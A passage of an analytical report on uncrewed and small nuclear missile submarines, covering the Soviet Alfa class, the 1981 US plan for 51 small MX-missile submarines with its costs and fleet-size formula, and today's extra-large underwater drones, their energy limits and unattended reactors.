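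Military Review also suggests that the Alfas went without a better torpedo because their crews were so small. That torpedo ran on hydrogen peroxide, which can explode if it decomposes, and a torpedoman had to check it constantly by sight and touch. An automatic system for monitoring the peroxide existed, but Military Review compares relying on it to playing with matches. The liquid-fuelled missiles on some Russian submarines would pose a similar problem for a boat with no crew.

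No reliable price for an Alfa has emerged. Thamm calls the programme's cost "almost prohibitive" and hard to estimate, and says titanium, which the hull was made of, costs three to five times as much as steel. In the Soviet Union, titanium sheet cost 14 roubles a kilogram when a loaf of white bread cost 20 kopecks. In 1973 the Krylov institute, which advised on warship design, proposed stopping the series and spending the money on Project 671RT, a more conventional attack submarine that was cheaper, quieter and better armed. The shipbuilding ministry refused, but the fleet received far fewer than the 30 Alfas in an early plan. The officers who defended the class in 2006 said that nobody had yet calculated how much its small crew had saved.

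### Why the boats were loud

The Alfas were loud at speed mainly because of the power they needed. The power a submarine needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so one with a top speed of 41 knots needs 12 to 20 per cent of its full power at 20 to 24 knots. The first boat's commander gave almost the same figures for its turbine, 12 to 24 per cent. At top speed the turbine, gears and pumps worked at five to eight times that level and shook the hull, while the fast-turning propeller churned the water. The noise also drowned out the boat's sonar, and Mikhailovsky wrote that the submarine was deaf by 20 knots.

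The small hull made the noise worse. Western navies had begun to mount machinery on flexible rafts, which keep vibration from reaching the hull but take up a lot of room. Automation added to the noise only indirectly, by allowing the designers to build such a small boat. They could have kept the small crew, settled for 25 knots and used the weight they saved to make the machinery quieter. A missile submarine patrols slowly, so the Alfa's noise at 40 knots is poor evidence of how loud an automated one would be. Over a long patrol, though, a small crew could make a boat louder, because there would be fewer people to replace noisy worn parts such as bearings.

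### What modern autonomy would change

Better electronics would remove some of the Alfa's problems. Software could take over much of the work at the consoles, duplicate circuits would make a blown fuse far less dangerous, and sensors on pipes and bearings could replace part of the warrant officers' rounds. A different reactor would eliminate the coolant problems, with or without a crew. A later Soviet water-cooled reactor, the OK-650, came close to the Alfa's reactor in size, weight and responsiveness.

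An uncrewed submarine would still need repairs, and these matter more on a missile submarine than they did on an Alfa. An Alfa could go out for a short mission and be repaired at the dockyard afterwards, but a missile submarine has to stay at sea for months. Petrov proposed putting less machinery in the boat so that less could break. Nobody has tested this idea, because the submarine that Malakhit built was much more complicated than the one he proposed.

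The Soviet Mike class, which followed the Alfa, was about 70 per cent larger, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1989) suggested that some of the extra space was for a bigger crew and for maintaining machinery on patrol. Army Recognition's *Russian Navy Looking at Ways to Reduce the Crew Size* (2016) reported that Russian military leaders were again considering highly automated submarines. A naval source in The Barents Observer's *Hunter for Red October plans for comeback* recommended a boat of normal size with proven machinery and a crew of 50 to 55, which might later fall to between 30 and 40.

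## The American plan of 1981 for 51 small missile submarines

Malakhit never built its small missile submarine, and no price for it has emerged. The United States later considered a fleet of small missile submarines in much more detail. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, contains a design and cost estimate for 51 diesel-electric submarines, each with four nuclear missiles and a crew of 45. The plan grew out of an earlier proposal for highly automated boats with crews of only 12 to 15.

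The missile was the MX, which was 22 metres long, carried ten warheads and was meant for use on land. Many American officials feared that accurate Soviet missiles could soon destroy about 90 per cent of the missiles in American silos. President Jimmy Carter wanted to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter. This would work only while the Soviet Union had too few warheads to hit them all, and the analysts thought the United States might need 8,250 shelters by 1990. Submarines at sea avoided this problem, because extra warheads are of little use against a target whose position is unknown.

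### From 12 sailors to 45

The physicists Sidney Drell and Richard Garwin proposed putting the MX missile on small submarines near the American coast. Drell described the idea to senators in May 1980, in testimony printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *MX Missile Basing Mode* (1980). The navy would build either 80 boats of 450 tons with two missiles each, or 40 boats of about 1,000 tons with four, not counting the weight of the missiles. Fuel cells, which make electricity without an engine, would power the boats quietly, and they would not have to come up for air. Drell compared the automation to that of Skylab, the American space station of the 1970s. The crew would work in four watches of three or four people, monitoring the equipment, doing routine maintenance and keeping control of the missiles. Patrols would last about three weeks.

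The navy had already commissioned engineers to study the idea. According to System Planning Corporation's *An Assessment of Small Submarines and Encapsulation of Ballistic Missiles* (1980), the smallest suitable diesel boat would displace 3,708 tons submerged and need a crew of 45. Drell wanted to save money by using the missiles' guidance systems to find the boats' position. The engineers calculated that this would take up another 34 cubic metres and require eight more sailors. They also ruled out supply ships because nobody had a practical way to swap a 180-ton missile capsule at sea.

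Drell objected that the navy had designed a different submarine, a diesel boat that would operate up to 1,000 nautical miles from port. The longer range and the engines do explain some of the growth, but the missiles alone ruled out a very small hull. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* (1981), a critique of the plan, quotes Pentagon engineers who considered attaching two MX capsules to an existing German submarine of about 550 tons. The capsules would have cut its reserve of buoyancy from about 10 per cent to 4 per cent, too little for safety. The engineers thought the pressure hull, the watertight cylinder that houses the crew and machinery, would have to displace at least 1,100 tons. The crew also grew, much as the Alfa's had.

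*Small Submarine Basing of MX*, a chapter by congressional analysts, describes a design close to the navy's. Each boat would displace about 3,300 tons submerged and carry four missiles in steel capsules on top of the pressure hull. To fire a missile, the crew would release its capsule, which would float up and turn upright. At the surface, the capsule's ends would come off and the missile would ignite. The boats would operate from Alaska, Washington state and Rhode Island, spending 60 days at sea and then 25 in port. At any time, 28 would be at sea. Each would have to raise an air pipe and run its diesels for about two and a half hours a day to recharge its batteries.

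The analysts also sketched a nuclear version that would never need air from the surface. A small reactor, cooled by water that circulated without pumps, would supply heat to devices that turn it directly into electricity. These convert only 4 to 6 per cent of the heat, so the boat would still need batteries for short bursts of speed. But the power plant would have no pumps, turbines or generators to wear out, which could matter more than efficiency on a submarine with nobody aboard to repair it. The analysts estimated that each reactor would cost less than $20 million if a factory made at least six a year, though somebody would first have to build a prototype.

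### Why many small boats

The boats' main protection was the size of the ocean. To bomb the whole patrol area, the Soviet Union would have needed more than 30,000 powerful warheads. A random barrage of 2,300, enough to destroy half of the land-based shelters, might sink one or two boats. A submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles of where an aircraft had spotted it a day earlier, so an attacker would need 500 to 600 warheads to be sure of hitting it. If the search also produced 20 to 30 false alarms, the attacker would need another 10,000 to 15,000 warheads to cover them.

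Large submarines can hide in the same way, but an enemy would have to follow more of the small ones. Keeping 100 missiles at sea would take 28 of the small boats, allowing for missile failures, but only four or five of the navy's new Trident submarines, which had 24 missiles each. The analysts imagined a Soviet force of 300 to 600 search aircraft and 1,000 ships, with better sensors than they thought likely, and estimated that it might begin following two of the boats each day. A boat that was being followed could release a decoy, and its pursuer would have to guess which of the two targets was real. After ten decoys, the pursuer would have about one chance in a thousand of still following the submarine.

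Small boats would also put fewer missiles at risk when they fired, because a launch can reveal a submarine's position. A Trident that fired one missile would risk its other 23, while a small boat would risk three. A president could therefore order a limited strike without endangering much of the remaining force.

These advantages come from putting fewer missiles in each submarine, which a navy can do with or without a crew. They were also insurance against a hypothetical danger, since the analysts knew of no Soviet method that threatened the Tridents. Small, slow diesel boats have different signatures from large nuclear ones, so a discovery that exposed one type might not expose the other. But the analysts could not rule out a breakthrough that would expose both, a common-mode failure affecting most of the American deterrent.

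### Where the money went

The analysts estimated that the whole programme would cost $39.2 billion in 1980 dollars, including about ten years of operation. The table combines their figures for developing and buying each part.

| Item | Development ($bn) | Purchase ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 0.4 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 18% |
| Missiles | 6.1 | 5.4 | 11.5 | 29% |
| Missile capsules | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 5% |
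| Launch and fire-control systems | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 7% |
| Bases | – | 7.2 | 7.2 | 18% |
| Navigation aids | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4% |
| Operation and support to 2000 | – | – | 7.2 | 18% |
| All items | 7.2 | 24.9 | 39.2 | 100% |

Buying the 51 boats accounts for $6.7 billion, or 17 per cent of the total, at about $131 million each. The missiles cost far more, partly because the navy would have bought 470 to keep 100 ready at sea. System Planning Corporation made a similar estimate of 465, of which only 200 were for the boats to carry on patrol. Another 200 were for test firings over ten years, and the rest were mostly for trials of newly built boats. An uncrewed fleet would need at least as many tests. The bases also cost more than the boats, and most of their land was for keeping explosives at a safe distance.

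Removing the crew could therefore save only a small part of the total by making the hull cheaper. In the navy's version of the boat, the compartment for operations and living quarters was 35 metres long and took up about 28 per cent of the submarine's displaced volume. Removing all of it would save $1.9 billion across the fleet, or under 5 per cent of the total, if the price of each boat fell in proportion. In practice, some of that space held equipment that an uncrewed boat would also need. The hulls' share of the total was unusually low because these were simple diesel boats. By contrast, Columbia-class submarines cost about $10.5 billion each without missiles.

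Wages could affect the cost more than the hull does. The small boats needed 11 sailors per missile, while an Ohio with its original 24 missiles needed six or seven, so a fleet of many small boats has more to gain from automation than a few large ones do. The table also covers only about a third of a submarine's possible service life. At roughly $0.7 billion a year, 30 years of operation would cost about $21 billion, or 40 per cent of a larger total. The published figures do not separate wages from fuel, repairs and other operating costs, so the crew's share is unknown.

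Small boats were also an expensive way to keep missiles at sea. System Planning Corporation estimated that development and purchase would cost $295 million for each missile on patrol, against $155 million for Tridents. Over 25 years the figures were $475 million and $230 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the small boats because they would have carried the larger MX missile, but they needed an engine room, a sonar and a control room for every four missiles. A navy that splits its missiles among more hulls has to buy more sets of this equipment, and that would still be true without crews.

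### Why the navy did not build them

The Pentagon rejected Drell and Garwin's proposal in April 1980. It argued that the boats were unlikely to be cheaper than the shelters or ready before the 1990s, and that they would leave the country with only bombers and submarines and no land-based force. Drell replied that the Pentagon had overestimated the cost by about $10 billion. He wanted 40 boats instead of 50, simpler navigation equipment and two smaller bases instead of three. He pointed out that the navy had produced its first Polaris missile submarine in under four years. He also said the country would still have a land-based force, because about 800 older missiles would remain in their silos.

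Later studies gave Drell little support on cost or timing, although he had said that neither side's cost figures were firm enough to decide the matter. The Office of Technology Assessment found that its own version of the plan would cost about as much as Carter's shelters and would probably not enter service before 1990. Only two American shipyards were building submarines, and both were behind schedule. The plan would have needed three more yards, which had no current experience of building submarines.

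The Heritage Foundation added that large fuel cells were unproven and that Soviet ships could follow the boats from port. It cited a Pentagon official's estimate that ships and aircraft to protect the boats would cost another $10 billion to $15 billion. It also expected sailors to leave the service after repeated patrols in cramped quarters. The congressional analysts also warned that the navy had too few skilled people. Staffing is the only objection that an uncrewed design would clearly have answered.

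*Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, September 1981) reported that the air force opposed small submarines and the navy was uninterested. Some observers believed that the navy saw the small submarines as a threat to its Trident programme and wanted to avoid a dispute with the air force over who should control the missiles.

On 2 October 1981, President Ronald Reagan decided that the country would have 100 MX missiles, the first 36 in existing silos, and no shelters (Reagan, 1981, *Diary Entry*). He announced that construction of Trident submarines would continue (Reagan Library, 1981). The MX programme later shrank to 50 missiles, all in the vulnerable silos it was supposed to replace, after what Zwart (2012) describes as years of rivalry between the armed services, competition for money and opposition in Congress.

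Interest in smaller submarines continued after the plan ended. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft recommended research on boats with fewer missiles as a possible successor to the Trident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artful Compromise on Missiles*. Garwin thought the obvious reason was that a navy should not keep 200 warheads in one submarine indefinitely. The actual successor, the Columbia, will be larger.

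### How many boats keep 100 missiles ready

The congressional analysts worked out the size of the fleet with a formula in *Small Submarine Basing of MX* that also shows what longer patrols could save:

*N* = 100 / (*M* × (1 − *O*) × *A* × *W* × *S*)

Here *N* is the number of boats needed to keep 100 working missiles at sea, and *M* is the number of missiles per boat, which is four. *O* is the share of boats in overhaul, which the analysts set at a fifth. *A* is the share of time a boat spends at sea when it is not in overhaul, which is 60 days out of 85. *W* is the average share of missiles at sea that still work. *S* is the share of boats that survive an attack, which the analysts assumed to be all of them.

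Missile failures limit the useful length of a patrol. The capsules were outside the pressure hull, so even a crew could not repair a missile at sea. The analysts expected about 10 per cent of the missiles to have failed by day 60. If missiles fail at a constant rate, about 95 per cent work on average over the patrol, and the formula gives 47 boats. The analysts added four boats in case some missiles failed at launch, which made 51.

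A longer patrol wastes less time in port, but more missiles fail before the boat returns. For a patrol of *T* days, the average share of working missiles is

*W* = (*τ*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*τ*))

where *τ* is the average time before a missile fails, about 570 days at the 1981 rate. The next table is a new calculation for an uncrewed fleet on the 1981 assumptions, which the original analysts did not make. It keeps 25 days in port and a fifth of the boats in overhaul, and leaves out the four extra boats. Only the patrol length and the failure rate change.

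| Missiles that fail | Boats for 60-day patrols | Boats for 180-day patrols | Boats for year-long patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in 60 days (1981 assumption) | 46.6 | 41.5 | 45.2 |
| 10% in 180 days | 45.1 | 37.5 | 37.1 |
| 10% in a year | 44.7 | 36.5 | 35.2 |
| None | 44.3 | 35.6 | 33.4 |

With the missiles of 1981, lengthening patrols from 60 to 180 days would cut the fleet from about 47 boats to 42. Year-long patrols would require 45, because nearly half the missiles would have failed by the end. If missiles never failed, year-long patrols would require only about 34 boats. The fleet is smallest with patrols of about 160 days, and British crews already stay at sea that long, though in much larger submarines.

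A navy could get most of the same benefit by working faster in port. The analysts found that 41 boats would be enough even with 60-day patrols if a crewed boat spent 18 days in port instead of 25, and 15 per cent of the fleet were in overhaul instead of 20. But if an uncrewed boat needed 75 days of repairs after 180 days at sea, the fleet would have to grow to about 52. The diesel design carried enough fuel and supplies for only a little over 90 days, so a six-month patrol would require much larger tanks or the small reactor.

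Modern missiles are probably more reliable than the analysts assumed, but navies do not publish how many fail at sea. If only 10 per cent failed in a year, year-long patrols would need about 35 boats, nine or ten fewer than 60-day patrols. The analysts priced their four extra boats, with crews and missiles, at $1 billion to $2 billion, so ten fewer boats would save $2.5 billion to $5 billion in 1980 dollars. This saving is larger than what the navy could have saved by removing the whole living and operations compartment.

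The 10 per cent failure rate was for missiles kept ready to fire within a minute. The analysts expected fewer failures if the missiles stayed dormant and needed an hour's notice. A force meant only for a second strike could accept that delay, provided it could still receive its orders an hour after an attack.

The formula has no term for a boat that fails at sea, perhaps because the analysts expected the crew to fix it or bring it home. If missiles never failed, but one uncrewed boat in ten broke down in every 60 days at sea and was useless until its patrol was due to end, each breakdown would take four missiles out of action. The required fleet sizes would then be the same as in the first row of the table, with 45 boats needed for a year-long patrol.

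## The uncrewed submarines that navies have today

No navy has published a record of a large uncrewed submarine spending months at sea, so nobody can say how often an uncrewed missile submarine would break down on patrol. The closest existing vessels are extra-large uncrewed submarines (XLUUVs), the largest class of underwater drone, which are big enough to sail from port and carry torpedoes or mines. The United States, Australia, Britain and China all have them. None is known to carry nuclear weapons or a reactor. They run on batteries, which some recharge with a diesel engine.

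### Orca

Boeing builds the Orca for the US Navy, which ordered five in 2019, mainly to lay mines. The basic vehicle is about 16 metres long and can travel up to 12,000 kilometres, or 6,500 nautical miles, according to ynet's *ספינת אם" כזו עוד לא הייתה*, an Israeli news report. At three knots, a trip of that length would take three months. An extra payload section lengthens the vehicle by up to 10 metres and holds about seven tonnes.

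The original estimate for the five vehicles was $379 million, or $76 million each. By 2022, before several more years of delay, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) put the cost at $621 million, or $124 million each. Boeing was supposed to deliver the first vehicle in December 2020 and all five by the end of 2022. In July 2026 the GAO found that the programme had slipped by about five years after repeated setbacks (O'Connor, 2026, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*).

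In its 2022 audit, the office blamed the navy's management as well as the trouble with pressure vessels. The navy treated the Orca as an urgent need and let Boeing start building before the company had shown it was ready. Boeing already had a working prototype, the Echo Voyager, so the Orca was not a wholly new design.

Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told O'Connor that the United States has no major operational programme for large uncrewed submarines. He said the country has stopped and restarted its efforts to develop them. In March 2026 the Pentagon chose a younger company, Anduril, to build another extra-large vehicle.

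### Ghost Shark

Anduril also makes Australia's Ghost Shark. In September 2025 Australia signed a A$1.7 billion contract for five years of deliveries, maintenance and further development, on top of about A$140 million it had already spent, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025). The government has not said how many it is buying. N1's Croatian report *Otkrivene tri dosad čuvane tajne* says the first arrived in January 2026 and the navy expects dozens. If that means at least 24, each costs no more than A$71 million, or about US$46 million, including its share of the maintenance and development.

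Rahmat's *Australia acquires Ghost Shark XL-AUVs for navy* estimates from photographs that the vehicle is about six metres long and two metres high. Most of the hull fills with seawater and only the electronics and propulsion compartments are watertight, so the vehicle doesn't need a large pressure hull, which is expensive to make. In October 2026 the government announced that a Ghost Shark could lay up to 12 sea mines, launch aerial drones or carry equipment for special forces, according to The Straits Times' *Australia says unmanned submarine to carry mines, aerial drones*. Twelve mines would have to be small to fit in a vehicle of the size Rahmat estimates.

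The Ghost Shark is a version of Anduril's Dive-XL, which made a single 100-hour voyage in 2024. Anduril (2024) called this the longest voyage by a vehicle of its class and planned a fully submerged trip of 1,000 nautical miles for 2025. The Royal Institution of Naval Architects' *The extra-large AUV* gives a maximum demonstrated range of 2,000 nautical miles, which would take about 17 days at five knots.

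### Excalibur and the torpedo

Britain has one experimental vehicle, Excalibur, which is 12 metres long and two metres across and displaces 19 tonnes, according to the Royal Navy (2025). The navy ordered it in 2022 for £15.4 million from MSubs, a small company in Plymouth. Army Recognition's *UK Excalibur Unmanned Submarine first sea trial strengthens AUKUS Maritime projection* (2025) reports an endurance of more than 30 days, and ynet reports a range of up to 1,800 kilometres. If both figures are right, Excalibur averages little more than one knot over a 30-day mission, so it must spend much of the time drifting or waiting.

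On 13 September 2026, Excalibur launched an American Mk 48, the heavy torpedo that US submarines use against ships and other submarines, at a test range in north-west Scotland. Neither navy had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine before, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). AUKUS is the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States.

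The Mk 48 is 5.8 metres long, too long for Excalibur's payload bay. Video of the launch suggests that engineers hung it from a cradle under the hull (Military Times, *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible*, 2026). It weighs about 1.7 tonnes, nearly a tenth of Excalibur's weight. The torpedo is about a third of a tonne heavier than the water it displaces, so Excalibur would have had to take in water after releasing it to avoid rising.

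The trial showed that Excalibur could carry the torpedo, exchange data with it and release it. Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* describes a three-week experiment with special equipment for firing and controlling the weapon. TechRadar's *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel* (2026) reports that the work took seven months from approval to launch. That is fast for a weapon and a vehicle that different countries had designed separately.

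The test used an inert torpedo to check the connection between weapon and vehicle, according to *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026). It did not show that an uncrewed submarine can fight. *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) says that the launch was remote, which suggests that a person ordered it. The navies did not report that Excalibur found a target, distinguished it from a neutral ship or hit anything. They left tactics and command and control to a later project that will use the Dive-XL.

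In August 2025 operators at a control centre in Australia steered Excalibur in British waters, more than 10,000 miles away. The Maritime Executive notes that it is unclear how the link worked or how much they knew about the vehicle's surroundings. Without those details, the trial provides little evidence about whether a government could communicate with a submarine that was trying to hide.

Ukraine used an underwater drone against a Russian submarine in the Black Sea in December 2025. The drone was itself the weapon, rather than a platform for launching weapons.

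### China's larger vehicles

China showed two types of extra-large uncrewed submarine at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Both are about 18 to 20 metres long. The AJX002 is 1 to 1.5 metres in diameter and the HSU100 is about twice as wide, according to estimates that Naval News published before the parade in *What The World Is About To Learn About China’s Extra-Large Underwater Drones*.

The AJX002 lays mines. Naval News' *China's New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* estimates its range at about 1,000 nautical miles, assuming batteries fill half the hull. That may be too low, since a Norwegian vehicle of similar diameter and half the length has an advertised range of 1,200 nautical miles. The AJX002 has a small sonar for avoiding obstacles but no visible sensors for finding ships. It cannot hover and probably needs hundreds of metres to turn. The HSU100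 has masts and a sonar array along its side, so it may be able to hunt.

China has been testing two much larger vehicles off the island of Hainan and hides them in floating docks. They are 40 to 42 metres long, as long as some crewed submarines. Naval News' *China Moves Two Super-Sized ‘XXL’ Uncrewed Submarines To South China Sea* puts them at 10 to 20 times the size of European vehicles, which would be 190 to 380 tonnes if Excalibur is the European standard. A crewed submarine of that length typically carries eight heavy torpedoes, and one without a crew might carry more. The vehicles probably have diesel generators, large batteries or both, and Naval News found no evidence of nuclear propulsion. Asia Times gives their range as roughly 18,520 kilometres, which looks like a rough estimate because it is exactly 10,000 nautical miles.

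China may also be building a ship to carry uncrewed submarines. In *China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership*, Sutton (2026) identifies a vessel in a Chinese shipyard as probably the first designed to deploy them. It is about 200 metres long and could hold four large ones, and it could also maintain them far from home, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Mothership Could Change Undersea Warfare* (2026).

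Almost everything outsiders know about these vehicles comes from satellite images and the parade. Jones warns that there is no real way to tell whether the vehicles are operational or a form of misdirection.

### How they compare with a missile submarine

The table compares these vehicles with a Columbia-class missile submarine. The sizes of the Ghost Shark and all the Chinese vehicles are estimates by outside observers. The weights of the two parade vehicles are rough calculations that treat each as a solid cylinder in seawater.

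| Vessel | Length × width (m) | Displacement (tonnes) | Payload | Range (nautical miles) | Endurance | Price each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 16 × 2.6, or 26 long with payload section | 45 without payload section | about 7 tonnes | 6,500 | about 90 days at 3 knots | $124m (2022) |
| Ghost Shark | 6 × 2 | not public | up to 12 mines | 2,000 (Dive-XL) | about 17 days at 5 knots | at most about $46m, with support |
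| Excalibur | 12 × 2 | 19 | one 1.7-tonne torpedo, carried outside | 970 | over 30 days | £15.4m |
| AJX002 | 18–20 × 1–1.5 | 14–36 | mines | about 1,000 | not public | not public |
| HSU100 | 18–20 × 2–3 | 58–145 | not public | not public | not public | not public |
| China's largest | 40–42 × unknown | 190–380 | perhaps 8 or more torpedoes | perhaps 10,000 | not public | not public |
| Columbia | 171 × 13 | 21,000 | 16 missiles, about 940 tonnes | no fuel limit | about 75-day patrols | $10.5bn, without missiles |

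The US Navy could buy about 85 Orcas for the price of one Columbia, but only because the Orca is so much smaller. A Columbia costs about $500,000 a tonne, Excalibur about $1 million, and the Orca $2.8 million. Even if the payload section doubled the Orca's weight, the vehicle would still cost $1.4 million a tonne. These figures overstate what the two uncrewed vehicles would cost in a long production run, because both are prototypes or close to it. Still, they are no evidence that removing the crew makes a submarine cheaper for its size.

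### Why none could carry a Trident

The Trident II, the missile on American and British submarines, is 13.4 metres long and 2.1 metres in diameter, and weighs about 59 tonnes. It takes up about 47 cubic metres, so it is heavier than the water it displaces.

Excalibur is shorter than the missile and weighs a third as much. The Ghost Shark is less than half the missile's length, and the AJX002 is narrower than the missile. The Orca's payload section is wide enough but three metres too short, and the missile weighs about eight times what the section can carry. The HSU100 might be long and wide enough to enclose the missile, but the missile would make up at least 40 per cent of the vehicle's weight, leaving too little weight for the batteries, motor and pressure-resistant structure.

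China's largest vehicles come closer to being able to carry a Trident, but none could hold one upright, as a missile submarine does, because the hull would have to be more than 13 metres deep. The missile would have to lie flat, perhaps in a floating capsule like those in the American plan of 1981. The MX capsule in that plan weighed almost twice as much as the missile inside it. At the same ratio, a Trident capsule would weigh about 110 tonnes, 29 to 58 per cent as much as the whole vehicle. Pentagon engineers judged it unsafe for a German submarine to carry two MX capsules, which together weighed about 65 per cent as much as the submarine.

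At the upper end of the size estimate, weight alone does not rule out carrying a single missile. But designers would have to rearrange the whole vehicle around it, with new ballast tanks, launch equipment and far more buoyancy, which would in effect make it a different submarine. A smaller missile would be easier to carry but would have fewer warheads or a shorter range, and a shorter range would force the submarine to patrol closer to its targets.

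### Energy without a reactor

*Large Naval UUVs*, by Binns, Harris and Payne, three engineers at the British firm Steller Systems, presents a design that shows how energy limits an uncrewed submarine. The vehicle was meant to travel at five knots for two or three months and fit into two shipping containers. The design has a battery of about 1,000 kilowatt-hours and one 80-kilowatt diesel generator. The battery was to take the vehicle 200 nautical miles into a sensitive area and the same distance back without surfacing. At five knots the round trip takes 80 hours, so the vehicle can use only 12.5 kilowatts on average, about as much as a few electric ovens.

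The generator has to run for about a sixth of the time, or nearly four hours a day, to replace that energy. The generator needs air, so the vehicle must come up and raise a pipe. Binns and colleagues found this the most demanding part of the voyage. The vehicle has to avoid ships and hold its depth among the waves while several openings in its hull let in air and cooling water and let out exhaust. A vessel this small would be mostly awash and at risk of detection. In bad weather it might have to wait for days at depth, with most of its equipment switched off.

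A missile submarine uses far more power. A large one might still have a hotel load of about 1.4 megawatts with nobody aboard. The Steller battery would supply this for 43 minutes. Lithium batteries storing 200 kilowatt-hours a tonne would have to weigh about 12,600 tonnes to supply it for a 75-day patrol, excluding propulsion. That is more than half the weight of a Columbia. Diesel fuel to generate the same electricity would weigh about 630 tonnes, but diesel engines need air, so a submarine meant to stay hidden would have to come up to the surface every day or two.

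A smaller and simpler missile submarine would need less power, and the 1981 plan shows that engineers thought a diesel one feasible. But a submarine needs a reactor to stay hidden continuously for months. Speed is another reason to use a reactor. The Steller vehicle has a top speed of 10 knots, at which it uses roughly four times as much propulsion energy per mile as at five. Jones similarly says that, for the Orca and its successors, crossing the Atlantic or Pacific uses up much of the vehicle's space, energy and computing power.

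### Repair with nobody aboard

A 180-day patrol is 43 times as long as the Dive-XL's 100-hour voyage, so machinery has much more time to fail. If failures come at a constant rate, a vehicle with a 99 per cent chance of completing 100 hours without a serious failure has a 0.99⁴³, or about 65 per cent, chance of completing 180 days. If its chance for 100 hours is 95 per cent, its chance of completing the patrol is 11 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of completing the patrol, the vehicle could suffer a serious failure only about once in 840 100-hour voyages. Proving that reliability by testing would take years, even with a large fleet.

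The usual remedy is to fit spares that take over automatically. Binns and colleagues expect an uncrewed submarine to need three sets of critical navigation equipment, with software that compares them and ignores any set whose readings differ from those of the other two. If each set has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the patrol, the chance that at least two will last is 97 per cent. Boeing's Echo Voyager has four main computers and six emergency controllers. But three identical sets can share the same software fault, which comparing them would not reveal.

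Big machinery is harder to duplicate. The Steller engineers considered several diesel generators and settled on one, because each extra engine needs its own fuel, cooling and exhaust systems. They relied on the battery to get the vehicle out of a sensitive area if the engine failed. The propeller has no spare either, although small thrusters could bring the vehicle home slowly. The valves that close the air and exhaust openings need backups, because the vehicle would sink if one stayed open during a dive.

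Each addition makes the submarine bigger and more expensive, and the higher cost justifies still more protection against losing it. Binns and colleagues describe this as a spiral that can cancel the advantages of having no crew. They suggest accepting some failures instead. A survey vehicle that can no longer go fast or hold its depth precisely may still finish its work, and occasionally losing a cheap one is acceptable.

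A missile submarine has much less scope for such savings. The Steller design saves space by cutting reserve buoyancy from the usual 10 per cent to about one per cent. This reserve keeps a submarine afloat after it takes on some water. The engineers also argue that safety margins can be lower in places, since nobody aboard would be in danger if the vehicle sank. Neither saving would be acceptable on a vessel with nuclear warheads, because if it sank, its owner would have to recover them from the seabed before somebody else did.

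A mothership such as the one China seems to be building could also address both limits by carrying uncrewed submarines across an ocean, then recharging and repairing them every few weeks. That suits minelayers, which need to be near a coast only briefly, better than a nuclear deterrent, because an enemy who follows the ship learns roughly where its submarines are.

### Reactors that run by themselves

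Russian engineers have designed reactors to work under water with nobody nearby. One is a nuclear turbine generator to power equipment on the seabed beneath the Arctic ice, where a diesel engine could not get air. Malakhit, the bureau that designed the Alfa, has proposed putting it in a submarine for work under the ice. That submarine would have a crew for other tasks, but nobody would attend the reactor or the propulsion machinery. Covert Shores also describes a larger module of 10 to 50 megawatts, cooled by lead and bismuth and based on the Alfa's technology. Even the 10-megawatt version would have 125 times the power of the Steller generator.

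Neither design is known to have been completed. In the 1980s the Soviet navy tested a small auxiliary reactor on a diesel submarine, but with a crew aboard. Russia's Poseidon torpedo has an unattended reactor, though it only has to work for a one-way trip.

The Soviet Union had more experience with unattended reactors in space. Between 1970 and 1988 it launched about 30 radar satellites with small reactors, which ran for weeks or months without repair. At the end of each mission, the satellite was supposed to push its reactor into a higher orbit, where it would stay for centuries while its radioactivity declined. This failed on Kosmos 954, which scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada in January 1978. The satellites show that engineers can build a reactor that runs unattended for months, but keeping it safe after a fault may be harder.

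A faulty reactor is in some ways easier to deal with at sea than in orbit. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, at first about 7 per cent of its full power and less than 1 per cent after a day. For a 30-megawatt reactor, that is about two megawatts at first and under 300 kilowatts a day later. The surrounding water could carry this heat away if the designers gave it a path that needed no pumps, as in the small American reactor of the 1981 plan.

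Other dangers are harder to prevent through design. On the Alfa submarine K-123, radioactive metal escaped through a valve left open. An uncrewed boat would spare sailors the exposure, but nobody would be aboard to close the valve. Binns and colleagues note that the main danger to life from an uncrewed submarine is collision with another ship, and that for their vehicle, sinking is often safer than surfacing in a shipping lane. If the submarine carried a reactor, a collision or sinking could release radioactive material. If it also stayed silent to avoid detection, its owner might not learn of the accident for weeks or know where to look.

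Someone else might find the boat first. In September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have captured two small American underwater drones in the Strait of Hormuz, according to O'Connor. Whoever found a nuclear-powered boat would also get its reactor fuel.

Covert Shores expects Russia to have an uncrewed nuclear-powered submarine long before any Western navy does, partly because the West would first have to develop a new reactor. It also expects Western governments to face an environmental backlash if they put unattended reactors in the oceans, and thinks Russia would care less about one.

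## What a submarine gives away with and without a crew

Removing the crew from a missile submarine might make it harder to find, because there would be no noise from people walking about, dropping tools or washing dishes, or from the machines that keep them alive. But an enemy listens mainly for propulsion machinery. An uncrewed boat would still need that machinery and would have no crew aboard to help keep it quiet.

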